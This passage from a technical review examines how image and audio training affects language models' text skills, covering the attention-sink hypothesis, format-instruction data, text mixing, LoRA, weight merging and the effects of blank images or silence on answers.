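Removing the visual content barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. At matched sizes and budgets, text loss differed by −0.095% to +0.128%, averaging −0.006%. Average scores on 15 general language benchmarks were also close. If images neither help nor harm text prediction, the saving in text compute probably came from the captions and documents around them.

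The spatial advantage, by contrast, seems to come from the pictures. On a broader set of 15 text-only spatial benchmarks, the largest model trained with images averaged 44.3% and its padded twin 39.9%. The image-trained model was ahead at five of the six sizes, though by only about 1.2 points at 590 and 874 million parameters. The most lasting gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning moves. In Blocksworld, where a model must write a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, the image-trained model solved 27.6% of problems and its twin 21.0%.

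The image-trained model produced fewer legal plans that missed the goal (523 against 1,121), but more plans that failed on an impossible move, such as picking up a block with another on top of it (882 against 427). The overall success rate does not show either change, though both matter to anyone relying on such a model to check plans.

A larger experiment also suggests that the words in captions, rather than the images, make a model worse at predicting text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 520 billion text tokens, with or without another 520 billion multimodal tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On text similar to the training data, the model trained on text and silent, uncaptioned video had slightly lower perplexity than the text-only model, while the model trained on text and captioned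 images had the highest. Because video adds a great deal of visual material but no words, Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions were shifting the model's predictions away from ordinary prose.

To check this explanation, the researchers measured how far three sets of captions were from the main text corpus and compared the resulting models. Captions rewritten by a model and captions from a commercial photo library were both further from the corpus than the original web captions, and the models trained on them were worse at predicting text. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covered only three sets, which also differed in their pictures or level of detail.

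However, even with the same amount of text, every multimodal mixture, including the one with video, did worse than text alone on a second collection of writing that was less like the training data. The differences were small, but they appeared even though the multimodal models had processed twice as many tokens as the text-only model. Wu and colleagues found no such general loss, perhaps because their mixtures contained far less multimodal data or because their benchmarks measured something else.

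The design of these models also limits the comparison. They generate images as well as read them, and they process text and visual tokens through partly separate layers. In a related test, switching from shared to separate layers lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. A model that uses the same layers for text and images might therefore lose more text performance when trained on the same data.

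### When to add the images

Keh and colleagues tested adding images partway through pretraining. They used copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model that its developers had saved at different points between the start and end of its training on 4.3 trillion text tokens. They trained each copy on 28 billion more tokens, 90% text and 10% image captions, and then tuned it on image instructions.

Copies of the model that had more text training before images were added did better on both text and image tasks, up to 80% of the way through text training. Adding images after text training had finished gave worse results than adding them at 80%, with a difference of about 2% on the main average of six tasks.

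The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may explain the result instead of the timing. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. The 80% copy could continue on its original schedule, but the finished model's rate had fallen almost to zero, so Keh and colleagues had to raise it again before adding images. Large steps can disrupt a finished model by themselves. Keh and colleagues acknowledge this difference and recommend continuing an unfinished run over restarting a finished one. Putting a finished model through the same restart with text alone would show how much of the drop was due to the images.

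When training continued from the 80% copy, a small share of captioned images slightly improved text scores, while larger shares lowered them. Training on captioned images alone sharply reduced both text and visual scores. For models of this size, Keh and colleagues recommend that visual data make up 10% to 20% of the mix.

They also trained models from scratch on 28 billion tokens, and every increase in the share of images hurt text performance. This seems to contradict the equal scores in the native pretraining experiment, but the two comparisons hold different things fixed. This one fixes the total number of tokens to keep compute equal, so a mix that is half captions leaves only 14 billion tokens of ordinary text. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of adding images from the effect of removing text. The total is also so small that losing any text hurts performance.

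The last stage, tuning on image instructions, also lowered text scores. Visual scores improved with up to four passes through the data, but further passes hurt both visual and text scores. Two passes kept most of the visual improvement with a smaller loss on text. In both this experiment and the 3-billion-parameter tuning experiment, much of the damage occurred during instruction tuning, although Keh and colleagues had no copy tuned on text instructions for comparison.

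### What small models and average scores can hide

The native pretraining results are reassuring about general language ability, but they provide little evidence about the skills that suffered most in the tuning experiment. Wu and colleagues tested their models before any instruction tuning, usually with worked examples in the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, they counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer. IFEval was not among the 16 benchmarks. A natively trained model could match its text-only counterpart on all 16 and still follow written instructions less reliably after both had been tuned for conversation.

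The smallest models also scored poorly on text even without images. With 71 million active parameters, the text-only model scored 26.4% on a version of MMLU where guessing gives 25%, 52.5% on WinoGrande where guessing gives 50%, and 1.9% on mathematical word problems. Even severe interference from images could hardly lower these scores, so similar scores from the models trained with and without images are weak evidence at this size that images are harmless.

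At the largest size, the overall average can hide changes in single skills. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model with the most image data scored 40.8% and the matching text-only model scored 45.0%, although the image model had the higher overall average. The difference may be noise, since the text-only model's score had risen from 39.8% to 45.0% between its last two checkpoints. It could also be a real loss in reasoning, and repeating each run with different random starting weights would help to show which. None of these experiments measured refusals, calibration or the grading of other models' work, so they can't rule out changes in those.

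It is also unclear how the results extend to much larger models. Srivastava and colleagues cite PaLM-E, a 2023 multimodal model for controlling robots. Its 12-billion-parameter version lost 87.3% of its performance on language generation tasks, while its 562-billion-parameter version lost only 3.9%. In their own experiments with Pythia, the loss did not shrink steadily with size. On LAMBADA, it fell from 12.0 points at 160 million parameters to 5.0 at 1 billion, then rose to 9.2 at 2.8 billion.

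## Why image training damages some text skills, and which repairs work

In the matched training runs, tuning on images reduced a model's ability to follow written instructions much more than tuning on text did. The most detailed explanation comes from Choi and colleagues, who think the cause is damage to the attention sink, an early token that absorbs attention the model has no other use for. A simpler explanation is that image instructions rarely specify an output format, so the model gets worse at following one for lack of practice. Attempts to repair the damage offer some evidence about its cause, but most of the researchers who tried them didn't measure instruction following.

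### Attention and the attention sink

Each layer of a language model contains a number of attention heads, which move information between tokens. Suppose a head is processing a token with vector *x*. It multiplies *x* by a learned matrix *Q* to get a query, and multiplies the vector *y* of each token up to that point by another learned matrix *K* to get a key. Each token's score measures how well its key matches the query:

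*score* = (*Q* · *x*) · (*K* · *y*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the query. The head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get attention weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The head then collects information from the tokens in those proportions.

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. For example, a head that matches closing brackets with opening ones has nothing to match in most sentences. Trained models tend to put this spare attention on an early token, often the first, whatever that token is. This token is called the attention sink, and it keeps spare attention from spreading over words that are irrelevant to the head's task. The sink's vector is also unusual in having a few extremely large entries.

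Choi and colleagues use these facts to explain how image training could cause formatting errors:

1. Image training slightly changes the query and key matrices.
2. The change in a token's score grows with the size of its vector, so the sink's score can change far more than an ordinary token's.
3. If the sink's score falls relative to the others, the attention it used to absorb spreads over irrelevant tokens.
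4. The model loses track of details such as a word limit or a required phrase, and fails tests that check them strictly.

The link between a weaker sink and failed tests is a hypothesis. The rest is simple algebra combined with measurements of trained models.

### Sink Strength and the margin bound

To measure the sink before any image training, Choi and colleagues run 15 short prompts through the text-only model. At each position, for each head in roughly the last ten layers, they find the token with the largest attention weight, *a*, and treat it as the sink. Sink Strength is the median log-odds of that weight:

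*S* = median of log(*a* / (1 − *a*))

A value of zero means the sink gets half of the attention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a Sink Strength of +1.18. Since *e* to the power of 1.18 is about 3.25, the sink typically gets 3.25 times as much attention as all the other tokens combined, or 3.25 / 4.25 = 76% of the total. Qwen3-8B scores +2.36, so its sink typically gets about 91%. One weakness is that a head focusing sharply on a relevant word also raises *S*, because the formula doesn't require the top token to be an early one.

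How much of the sink survives training depends on its original lead and on how far training disturbs that lead. Let *G* be the log-odds for one head at one position before training, so that *S* is the median of *G*. Let *P* be the largest change that training makes to the difference between the sink's score and any other token's score. If *a*′ is the sink's attention weight after training, then

1 − *a*′ ≤ *σ*(*P* − *G*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

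The share of attention that goes to tokens other than the sink has an upper limit, which is low when the sink's original lead (*G*) is much larger than the disturbance from training (*P*). Before training, the ratio of all other attention to the sink's attention is *e* to the power of −*G*. Training can multiply each token's part of that ratio by at most *e* to the power of *P*, so the new ratio is at most *e* to the power of *P* − *G*. For example, with *G* = 3 and *P* = 0.4, the sink starts with 95% of the attention and keeps at least 93%.

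A second bound describes what determines *P*. If training changes neither matrix by more than a small amount *ε*, then, ignoring terms in *ε*²,

*P* ≤ *c* · *ε* · |*x*| · (|*Q*| + |*K*|) · (|*s*| + |*y*|) / √*d*

where *c* is a constant, *s* is the sink's vector and *y* is the largest vector among the other tokens. The sink's huge entries make |*s*| large, so even a small change to the weights could do serious damage.

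Some models' designs remove this dependence. Qwen3 rescales each head's queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, so doubling a token's vector doesn't change its score, and the bound no longer depends on the sizes of the token vectors. Qwen2.5 doesn't do this. Olmo-3, the reference LLM for Molmo2-O, rescales all the heads in a layer together, so a head with small queries or keys ends up with small scores, and its sink has little lead to begin with.

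The table shows the median values for six released VLMs, in order from the smallest IFEval loss (1.8 points) to the largest (18.7).

| VLM | Rescaling in the reference LLM | Sink Strength *S* | Attention on the sink | Median *P* | *S* minus median *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | each head | +2.36 | 91% | 2.47 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | each head | +2.36 | 91% | 2.06 | +0.31 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | none | +1.44 | 81% | 2.53 | −1.09 |
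| InternVL3 | none | +1.18 | 76% | 3.40 | −2.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | none | +1.18 | 76% | 5.01 | −3.83 |
| Molmo2-O | whole layer | +0.24 | 56% | 3.25 | −3.01 |

A negative value in the last column means only that the bound allows most of the attention to leave the sink; it doesn't prove that the sink collapsed. *P* also counts changes that favor the sink, and the measured values include the effects of changes elsewhere in the network, which the bound on *P* leaves out.

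### How far the evidence supports the sink account

In the table, Sink Strength falls steadily as the losses grow. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, is 0.97, the highest value possible when two pairs of VLMs share the same *S*. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six VLMs have only four reference LLMs among them. A measure unrelated to the damage would put four models in the right order by chance one time in 24.

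The wider panel of 17 pairs is better evidence, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but it contains only 12 distinct values of *S*, and most pairs have a reference LLM from the Qwen family. The correlation is still about 0.82 among the 11 pairs whose reference LLM doesn't rescale each head separately. Among the six whose reference LLM does, it is slightly negative (about −0.3), although four of those six share the same *S*. So the measure seems to separate fragile backbones from sturdy ones, but it can't yet rank the sturdy ones. It also can't predict how much damage a particular training recipe will do. Llama-3.1 and Mistral have almost the same Sink Strength, yet the VLM based on Llama-3.1 lost twice as many points on IFEval.

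Something other than the rescaling might protect the sturdy models. Every reference LLM in the panel that rescales each head is a Qwen3 model, and Qwen3 also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data and other details. Choi and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a later training stage for only two of the six VLMs in the table, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, which had the smallest losses. That stage may have restored some of their instruction following.

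Several results fit the proposed mechanism poorly. *S* minus *P* predicts the failures slightly worse than *S* alone, with a correlation of 0.89. If a weaker sink causes the failures, *S* minus *P* should predict them better, because it includes the disturbance that actually took place. Choi and colleagues also measured how much attention the finished VLMs pay to the first token. LLaVA-OneVision gives it about 50% and InternVL3 about 0.005%, yet their IFEval losses differ by only one point. Within each VLM, attention to the first token was almost the same on prompts the model passed and those it failed. The researchers reply that the sink's condition is a property of the whole model and that averages over many heads can hide weak ones. Both points are reasonable, but they make the account harder to test.

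The timing in the 3-billion-parameter run is a bigger problem. Most of the IFEval loss came in the first 1,000 steps of image training, while Sink Strength (*S*) rose from +0.41 to +0.54. *S* fell to +0.20 only over the next 9,000 steps, as the IFEval score partly recovered. The sink's share of attention rose from 60% to 63% and then fell to 55%, a modest decline. Choi and colleagues conclude that *S* indicates the state a training run settles into rather than when the skill is lost. Even so, the sink weakened after the early loss, so the weakening can't have caused it. Damage to a few important heads might have, since *S* is a median and could miss it, but nobody has identified such heads.

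Direct interventions haven't settled the question either. Choi and colleagues added the rescaling step to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which normally lacks it, and then trained the model on images. It scored only 11 on IFEval at the first checkpoint and stayed behind an unmodified copy throughout. Developers therefore can't simply add the step to a finished model. But suddenly changing the size of every query and key could break a network by itself, so the result doesn't show whether the step protects a model that has had it from the start. A fairer test would first let the modified model recover through training on text. The researchers also propose switching off the rescaling in Qwen3 during image training to see whether instruction following collapses.

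In another test, the researchers replaced the ten largest entries in each of three sets of normalization scales in every layer of Qwen3-VL with average values. Altering all three sets at once lowered the IFEval score by 44 points, while the drops from altering each set separately added up to only 20. The sets evidently compensate for one another. But the researchers report only IFEval for this test, so the results can't rule out a general breakdown of the model.

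They also showed that the loss depends on the direction in which the weights move, not just how far. They added random noise to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, matched in size to the differences between its weights and Qwen2.5-VL's. The noise lowered its IFEval score by 61 points, whereas Qwen2.5-VL scored only 9.6 points below the original model. Image training therefore moves the weights in directions that do much less harm than random ones.

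### Too few instructions about format

The loss may have more to do with the instructions in the training examples than with the attention sink. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) built four small training sets from the same 5,000 photographs. Two contained the photographs, and two contained written captions instead. Only one set in each pair included instructions about the form of the answer, such as writing in lowercase. They used these sets to tune models based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

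The test required models to classify text using labels defined in the prompt. The labels were natural, meaningless (such as "foo" and "bar"), or reversed, so that the correct label for a favorable film review was "negative". A model can't do well on the reversed version by relying on the labels' usual meanings. The scoring also penalized extra words, so answering "the movie review is positive" when the prompt asked for one word earned 0.4 instead of 1.

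Models trained with format instructions generally followed the prompts better than models trained without them. With Llama 2 as the backbone, every tuned model scored below the original except the one trained on captions with format instructions. The model trained on captions without format instructions got worse even though its training included no images. Shiono and colleagues also found no explicit instructions about format in LLaVA's original set of image instructions.

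This explanation fits the sudden early loss in the 3-billion-parameter run better than the sink account does, since a model can pick up a new style of answering quickly. But it doesn't explain why VLMs built on Qwen3 tend to lose less than those built on Qwen2.5, unless the developers of the Qwen3-based models also used better data. Both explanations could be partly right, because the training data could determine how much pressure there is to change, and the backbone how much the model changes under that pressure. To separate them, a researcher could add format instructions to the image data and track both IFEval scores and the sink.

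### Mixing text into the training data

Adding more text examples should help if the loss comes from lack of practice. It should also help if image training damages the sink, because the sink stayed strong in the text-only run. Mixing in text is therefore a good repair to try, but its success wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *MLAN*, varied the share of text in a fixed total of 186,000 training examples. They started from two Llama models with a trained image projector but no instruction training. The table shows average scores on text and visual tests, in percent, and the number of tokens each mixture required.

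| Share of text examples | 3B model, text | 3B model, visual | 8B model, text | 8B model, visual | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 58.8 | 42.6 | 66.5 | 49.6 | none |
| 0% | 55.1 | 57.6 | 63.1 | 54.8 | 122 million |
| 6% | 58.7 | 57.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 117 million |
| 25% | 63.2 | 58.6 | 67.8 | 62.6 | 101 million |
| 75% | 64.5 | 59.1 | 71.6 | 62.3 | 60 million |
| 100% | 64.9 | 47.0 | 72.1 | 52.6 | 38 million |

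Raising the share of text in the training data from 25% to 75% removes two-thirds of the image examples, yet the visual scores hardly change. With 75% text, the text scores come within about half a point of those from training on text alone. Training also takes less compute, because each image adds 576 tokens. On CosmosQA, a reading test that requires common sense, the smaller model's score fell from 67.8% to 47.6% when trained with 6% text, but only to 64.8% when trained with 75% text.

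The total amount of training data was fixed, so the benefit could come from having more text or from having fewer images. The models had no earlier instruction training, so some of the improvement is new learning rather than protection of an old skill. Tu and colleagues did not test the models on IFEval, captioning, or reading text in images, and the last two might need more image examples. A text share of 75% is promising for general question answering, but other uses need their own tests.

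### Limiting what the training can change

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise between freezing the backbone and tuning all of it. They keep each original weight matrix fixed and add to it the product of two much narrower, trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Zhang and colleagues compared LoRA with full tuning on the same image data, using Qwen1.5-7B as the backbone. They also tested their own design, Wings, which adds two small attention modules beside the main attention in each layer, one focused on image tokens and the other on text tokens. A router sets how much each module contributes. The table gives scores in percent for two image encoders, so LoRA is best compared with full tuning on CLIP, and Wings with full tuning on SigLIP.

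| Test | Original LLM | Full tuning, CLIP | LoRA, CLIP | Full tuning, SigLIP | Wings, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.9 | 50.8 | 59.7 | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 71.1 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 57.7 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56.8 | 50.1 | 54.3 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | none | 34.6 | 32.3 | 35.1 | 39.9 |
| ScienceQA (science questions with images) | none | 74.3 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 78.8 |

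LoRA prevented most of the loss on MMLU and about half of it on reading, but scores on the visual tests were 2 to 5 points lower. It doesn't protect text skills reliably. With Vicuna as the backbone, LoRA lowered the MMLU score by more than 2 points, while full tuning barely changed it. A developer can also switch the adapter off for text-only requests, which restores the original model exactly. This is awkward in a long conversation that mixes text and images, because the stored results of earlier processing no longer match the weights in use.

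Wings kept nearly all of the original knowledge and reading scores and improved the visual scores, but it recovered little of the lost mathematics. Zhang and colleagues designed it after studying attention in more than 100 multimodal models. They measured how much attention each layer gave to the text before an image and to the text after it. Models in which the two amounts rose and fell together across the layers did better on text-only tests. Like the sink account, this explanation attributes the forgetting to disturbed attention, but the measurement needs an image in the input, whereas the forgetting shows up on questions without one.

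It is also unclear how much the extra modules in Wings help preserve text ability. Zhang and colleagues trained the main language model at a very low learning rate, and found that lower rates preserved text ability but limited visual learning. Some of the benefit may therefore come from changing the main model less.

A newer repair gives later layers access to the outputs of earlier ones, without changing attention between tokens. In *Mitigating the Reasoning Tax in Vision-Language Fine-Tuning with Input-Adaptive Depth Aggregation*, Ren, Yang and Wang (2026) suggest that tuning cuts later layers off from useful information computed earlier. They divided the 28 layers of Qwen3-VL-2B into four blocks. At the end of each block, a small module averages the current token vectors to form a query, uses it to look up saved vectors from earlier blocks, and adds the result to the current vectors. It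 does this separately for text and image tokens. Because the query depends on the input, the model can draw on different layers for different questions.

Tuning the model with LoRA lowered its average score on five reasoning tests from 57.3 to 52.2. Adding modules with a fixed query raised the average to 58.7, and letting the query depend on the input raised it to 61.7. That is 4.4 points above the score before tuning, so the modules must do more than reverse the loss.

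These results are weak evidence about text judgment because all five reasoning tests use images. The benefit also nearly disappeared with larger adapters, as the modules raised the average only from 54.8 to 55.3 at rank 32. This comparison is uncertain because the paper lists the main LoRA run with 7.6 million trainable parameters in one table and 3.8 million in another. Ren and colleagues tested only one small model and one dataset, so their method is not yet an established repair for text skills.

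### Merging the original weights back

Merging needs no further training. It combines the weights of the tuned model with those of the original language model, in the hope of keeping the visual skills and recovering the text skills. In its simplest form,

merged weights = original weights + *α* × (tuned weights − original weights)

An *α* of 0 gives the original model and an *α* of 1 gives the tuned one.

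Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, report good results from a more selective form of merging called Neuron-Fusion. They noticed that image tuning changes a small number of neurons much more than the rest, and guessed that these neurons hold the new visual skills, while small changes across many other neurons do most of the damage to language. Neuron-Fusion adds up the changes to each neuron's weights to find the neurons that changed most. It then uses an existing merging method to weaken or discard changes throughout the network. Finally, it restores the changes in the neurons that had changed most.

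The table shows results, in percent, for a LLaVA model based on Llama 3. The visual score for the original weights was measured by putting them back into the finished VLM.

| Weights | GSM8K | Text average | Visual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 75.6 | 62.9 | 48.6 |
| After image tuning | 55.2 | 57.1 | 64.8 |
| Task Arithmetic (shrinks every change) | 66.2 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| TIES (keeps only the largest changes) | 70.8 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
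| Neuron-Fusion with Task Arithmetic | 67.6 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Neuron-Fusion with Breadcrumbs | 70.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| DARE (drops changes at random, enlarges the rest) | 54.2 | 56.9 | 64.9 |

Neuron-Fusion recovered up to three-quarters of the lost mathematics score and lowered visual ability by about one point. Selecting neurons contributed little to this, since shrinking every change worked almost as well. TIES recovered slightly more text ability but lost more visual ability. DARE's failure is unsurprising, because it enlarges the changes that remain, which keeps their average effect the same and leaves roughly the tuned model with the same damage.

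Choi and colleagues tried seven standard merging settings on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, and none restored Qwen2.5-VL's instruction following. The two mildest, a plain average and a blend of 95% VLM with 5% reference LLM, mostly avoided further damage. Three stronger settings lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by tens of points. TIES and DARE did the most damage across both models. The pattern was similar on mathematics, graduate-level science and EQ-Bench.

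Both teams tested GSM8K, so the choice of tasks can't fully explain the conflict. But Yu and Ananiadou put eight worked examples in each prompt, while Choi and colleagues used none. Worked examples show a model what form the answer should take, so they may hide a formatting problem that merging failed to fix. Yu and Ananiadou did not test IFEval, so nobody has shown that merging can restore strict instruction following.

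The methods probably differed too, even where they have the same name. Task Arithmetic at full strength was one of the settings that lowered Qwen2.5-VL's results by tens of points. In the formula above, full strength means an *α* of 1, which returns the tuned model unchanged and so can't make it worse. Choi and colleagues must have combined the weights differently, perhaps by adding both models' changes to an older shared ancestor, which could easily change the weights too much. Their brief description of the test doesn't give the formula. The plain average is easier to compare because it corresponds to an *α* of 0.5, and it still produced no recovery.

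That leaves the models, which seem the most likely main reason. The LLaVA models were made by tuning a known language model on a fairly small set of image data, so each merge combined a model with its direct parent. Yu and Ananiadou designed their method for that situation and caution that it may not work for models trained independently. Qwen2.5-VL went through much more training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may not be its parent. Averaging two networks developed separately can produce one that does neither job well. Ratzlaff and colleagues succeeded in blending Mistral's weights back into a LLaVA model, which fits this explanation because Mistral was that model's parent.

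The Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6 would make a good test case because its parent is known and Choi and colleagues found that it scored 10.9 points below Mistral on IFEval. If merging recovered those points, the failures with the Qwen models would probably be due to their ancestry or to the merging settings. The same model could also test the sink account. If damage to the query and key matrices is the cause, restoring only those matrices to their original values should bring back much of the lost instruction following.

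## Text questions with a blank image, an irrelevant image or silence attached

The repairs described so far try to undo what image training did to a model's weights, and don't address the attachment effect (C − B), which comes from sending an irrelevant image or sound with a text question. Blank canvases barely change the accuracy of most VLMs compared with other meaningless images, but photographs and screenshots can lower it a lot. Silence can leave a model's accuracy exactly the same and still change one result in ten.

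### Photographs, screenshots and blank canvases

Cai and colleagues attached random pixels and mobile-app screenshots to multiple-choice text questions, in addition to the blank canvases and unrelated photographs. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in percent.

| Attached image | OpenBookQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 85.9 | 69.3 | 85.6 |
| Black canvas | 85.8 | 68.9 | 85.9 |
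| White canvas | 86.0 | 68.9 | 85.9 |
| Unrelated photograph | 77.5 | 63.7 | 83.7 |
| Unrelated screenshot | 69.3 | 57.0 | 79.6 |

The blank canvases gave almost the same results as random pixels. Screenshots lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on OpenBookQA, 12.3 on MMLU and 6.0 on ARC-Challenge. Screenshots usually contain words and buttons, which the model might treat as part of the question, but the experiment didn't separate the effects of words and other visual detail. The pattern varies between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 12.2 points on OpenBookQA with screenshots but less than 2 on each of the other tests.

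The comparison has an important flaw because every row includes an image. Cai and colleagues label the first row of their main results "original", which suggests a question without an image, but their appendix shows that these figures come from questions with random pixels attached. In the notation used earlier, the experiment compares several versions of C and has no B. It shows that a screenshot does more harm than random pixels, but not how much harm a screenshot does compared with no image.

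Random pixels aren't a neutral baseline either. Of 15 VLMs, 12 scored higher on OpenBookQA with either blank canvas, black or white, than with random pixels. Qwen2-VL-2B, for example, scored 63.4% with the black canvas, 63.8% with the white and 59.6% with random pixels. A blank canvas is probably the better control, but only a text-only run can show whether it lowers scores.

The color of the blank image usually matters little, though InstructBLIP-13B, an older model, scored 40.5% on MMLU with a black image and 42.9% with a white one. A careful test would use both colors and report the results separately, so that the effect of one color isn't mistaken for a general effect of attaching an image.

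This larger comparison did not include screenshots. Of its four image types, unrelated photographs gave the lowest scores for all 15 models on both OpenBookQA and MMLU. Some of the newer and larger models lost little. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 85.7% on OpenBookQA with a photograph and about 88% with a blank canvas. Cai and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. Results from the LLaVA-Next family broadly support this, but those from the Qwen2.5-VL family don't, since its 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models both lost 5.3 points on OpenBookQA when a photograph replaced random pixels.

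Two inconsistencies in the paper affect how far its numbers can be trusted. First, one table in the main text lists 62.4% and 56.4% as LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMLU scores, while other tables list these figures for OpenBookQA and give 46.3% and 45.2% for MMLU. The main-text table almost certainly has the wrong heading. The screenshot results use the same labels as the appendix, so the figures above are probably matched to the right tests.

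The detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show a loss of 5.6 points on MMLU from unrelated photographs, but the comparison of 15 models shows a loss of only 1.9 points for the same model. Ordinary variation between runs can't account for the difference, because Cai and colleagues report a standard deviation below 0.2 for repeated runs. The two tests may have used different photographs. If so, the size of the effect depends heavily on which irrelevant pictures a tester chooses. Blank canvases have the advantage that anyone can reproduce them exactly.

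### Silence can change answers without changing accuracy

Li and colleagues tested six open models that accept audio, with between 3 and 24 billion parameters, on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. They presented each written question either alone or with five seconds of silence, five seconds of quiet synthetic noise, or an everyday recording such as rain or an animal call. Adding audio usually lowered accuracy modestly, and many individual results changed.

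Let *g* be the number of questions that go from wrong to right when the sound is added, *l* the number that go from right to wrong, and *N* the total number of questions. The influence rate is (*g* + *l*) / *N* and the change in accuracy is (*g* − *l*) / *N*, so *g* and *l* can be calculated from these two figures. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% on GSM8K both without audio and with silence, so *g* and *l* must be equal. Its influence rate was 10.16%, which is 134 of the 1,319 questions. With silence, therefore, 67 answers went from right to wrong and 67 from wrong to right. The same calculation gives the following breakdown for other cases with silence.

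| Model and test | Accuracy without audio | Accuracy with silence | Influence rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GSM8K | 79.15% | 79.15% | 10.16% | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ARC-Challenge | 77.82% | 77.65% | 9.04% | 54 | 52 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, GSM8K | 81.20% | 80.21% | 12.96% | 92 | 79 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, ARC-Challenge | 78.84% | 76.28% | 15.70% | 107 | 77 |

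Only the last row shows a clear imbalance. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The results show no sign that silence made Qwen2.5-Omni-3B worse on average, but a user would still get a different result on about one question in ten, which matters when the model decides individual cases.

Even the influence rate misses switches from one wrong answer to another, because the model is wrong both times. Cai and colleagues define a broader measure, the prediction change rate, which counts every switch to a different answer. It is better for tasks with no agreed correct answer, but it can't show whether the changes help or hurt.

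### How much could be ordinary variation?

Some of the 134 changes might have occurred without the silence, if the researchers had simply asked the same questions twice. Li and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Identical inputs should then give identical answers, but the software may group requests differently each time, which slightly changes how the computer rounds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of a long solution may then differ.

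An example shows how such variation could produce the result. Suppose a model always gets the same result, right or wrong, on each of 80% of the questions, and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 20%. Two runs with identical inputs would score differently on about half of those uncertain questions, or 10% of the test, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. That closely resembles the GSM8K result for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Running the text-only questions twice and counting the changes would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues did not report doing so.

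Their comparison of silence with noise is a partial substitute. If the changes were only random variation between runs, any two conditions should differ by about the same amount, but some pairs differ more than others.

| Model and test | Text alone vs. silence | Text alone vs. noise | Silence vs. noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GSM8K | 10.2% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ARC-Challenge | 9.0% | 10.1% | 4.8% |
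| Phi-4-Multimodal, GSM8K | 13.0% | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, ARC-Challenge | 15.7% | 16.6% | 11.3% |

In every row, results with silence and with noise are closer to each other than either is to the results without audio, so attaching audio of any kind seems to push some answers in a consistent direction. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K, the 5.7% difference between silence and noise is about 75 questions. If random variation affects all conditions equally, it could account for at most about 75 of the 134 changes.

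This estimate is rough. The silent and noisy clips were the same length, so the computer may have rounded numbers more similarly in those two conditions than in the text-only one. The consistent part of the effect may also have little to do with sound, since any addition to a prompt, such as a pointless sentence, might change as many answers. Adding meaningless text with as many tokens as the audio would test this.

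Li and colleagues tested clips of 1, 5, 10 and 30 seconds. As the clips got longer, accuracy fell and the influence rate rose. Louder noise also did more harm. These trends are further evidence of a real effect, since random variation between runs wouldn't produce them. But longer clips also take up more tokens, so the result doesn't show whether silence itself or the length of the input is responsible.

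The influence rate rose sharply when Li and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly. But two text-only runs would also disagree more often at a high temperature. Without a comparison of text-only runs at the same temperature, the rise doesn't show that randomness makes the model more vulnerable to irrelevant audio.

### Why no image, a blank image and a blurred image are different controls

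Researchers who study visual benchmarks often remove or degrade an image to see whether a model needs it. The three usual controls change different things, so their results may not show how a blank attachment affects a model. Removing the image also removes its tokens. A blank canvas keeps the tokens but carries no information about the question. A blurred image keeps the tokens and some of the information, such as colors and the rough layout of a scene.

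Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing an image and degrading it had very different effects. On POPE, which asks whether an object appears in a picture, InternVL3-8B scored 98% with the original images and 50%, the same as guessing, without them. It scored 80% when black masks covered three-quarters of each picture. A quarter of the picture remains visible in that condition, so it isn't a blank image, despite having "black" in its name. Their "blur" condition mixes each picture with random noise rather than applying an ordinary blur.

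The choice of control can also change how often a model expresses doubt. When Lan and colleagues offered "unknown" as an answer, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of questions with very noisy images, 5% of those with mostly blacked-out images and none of those without an image.

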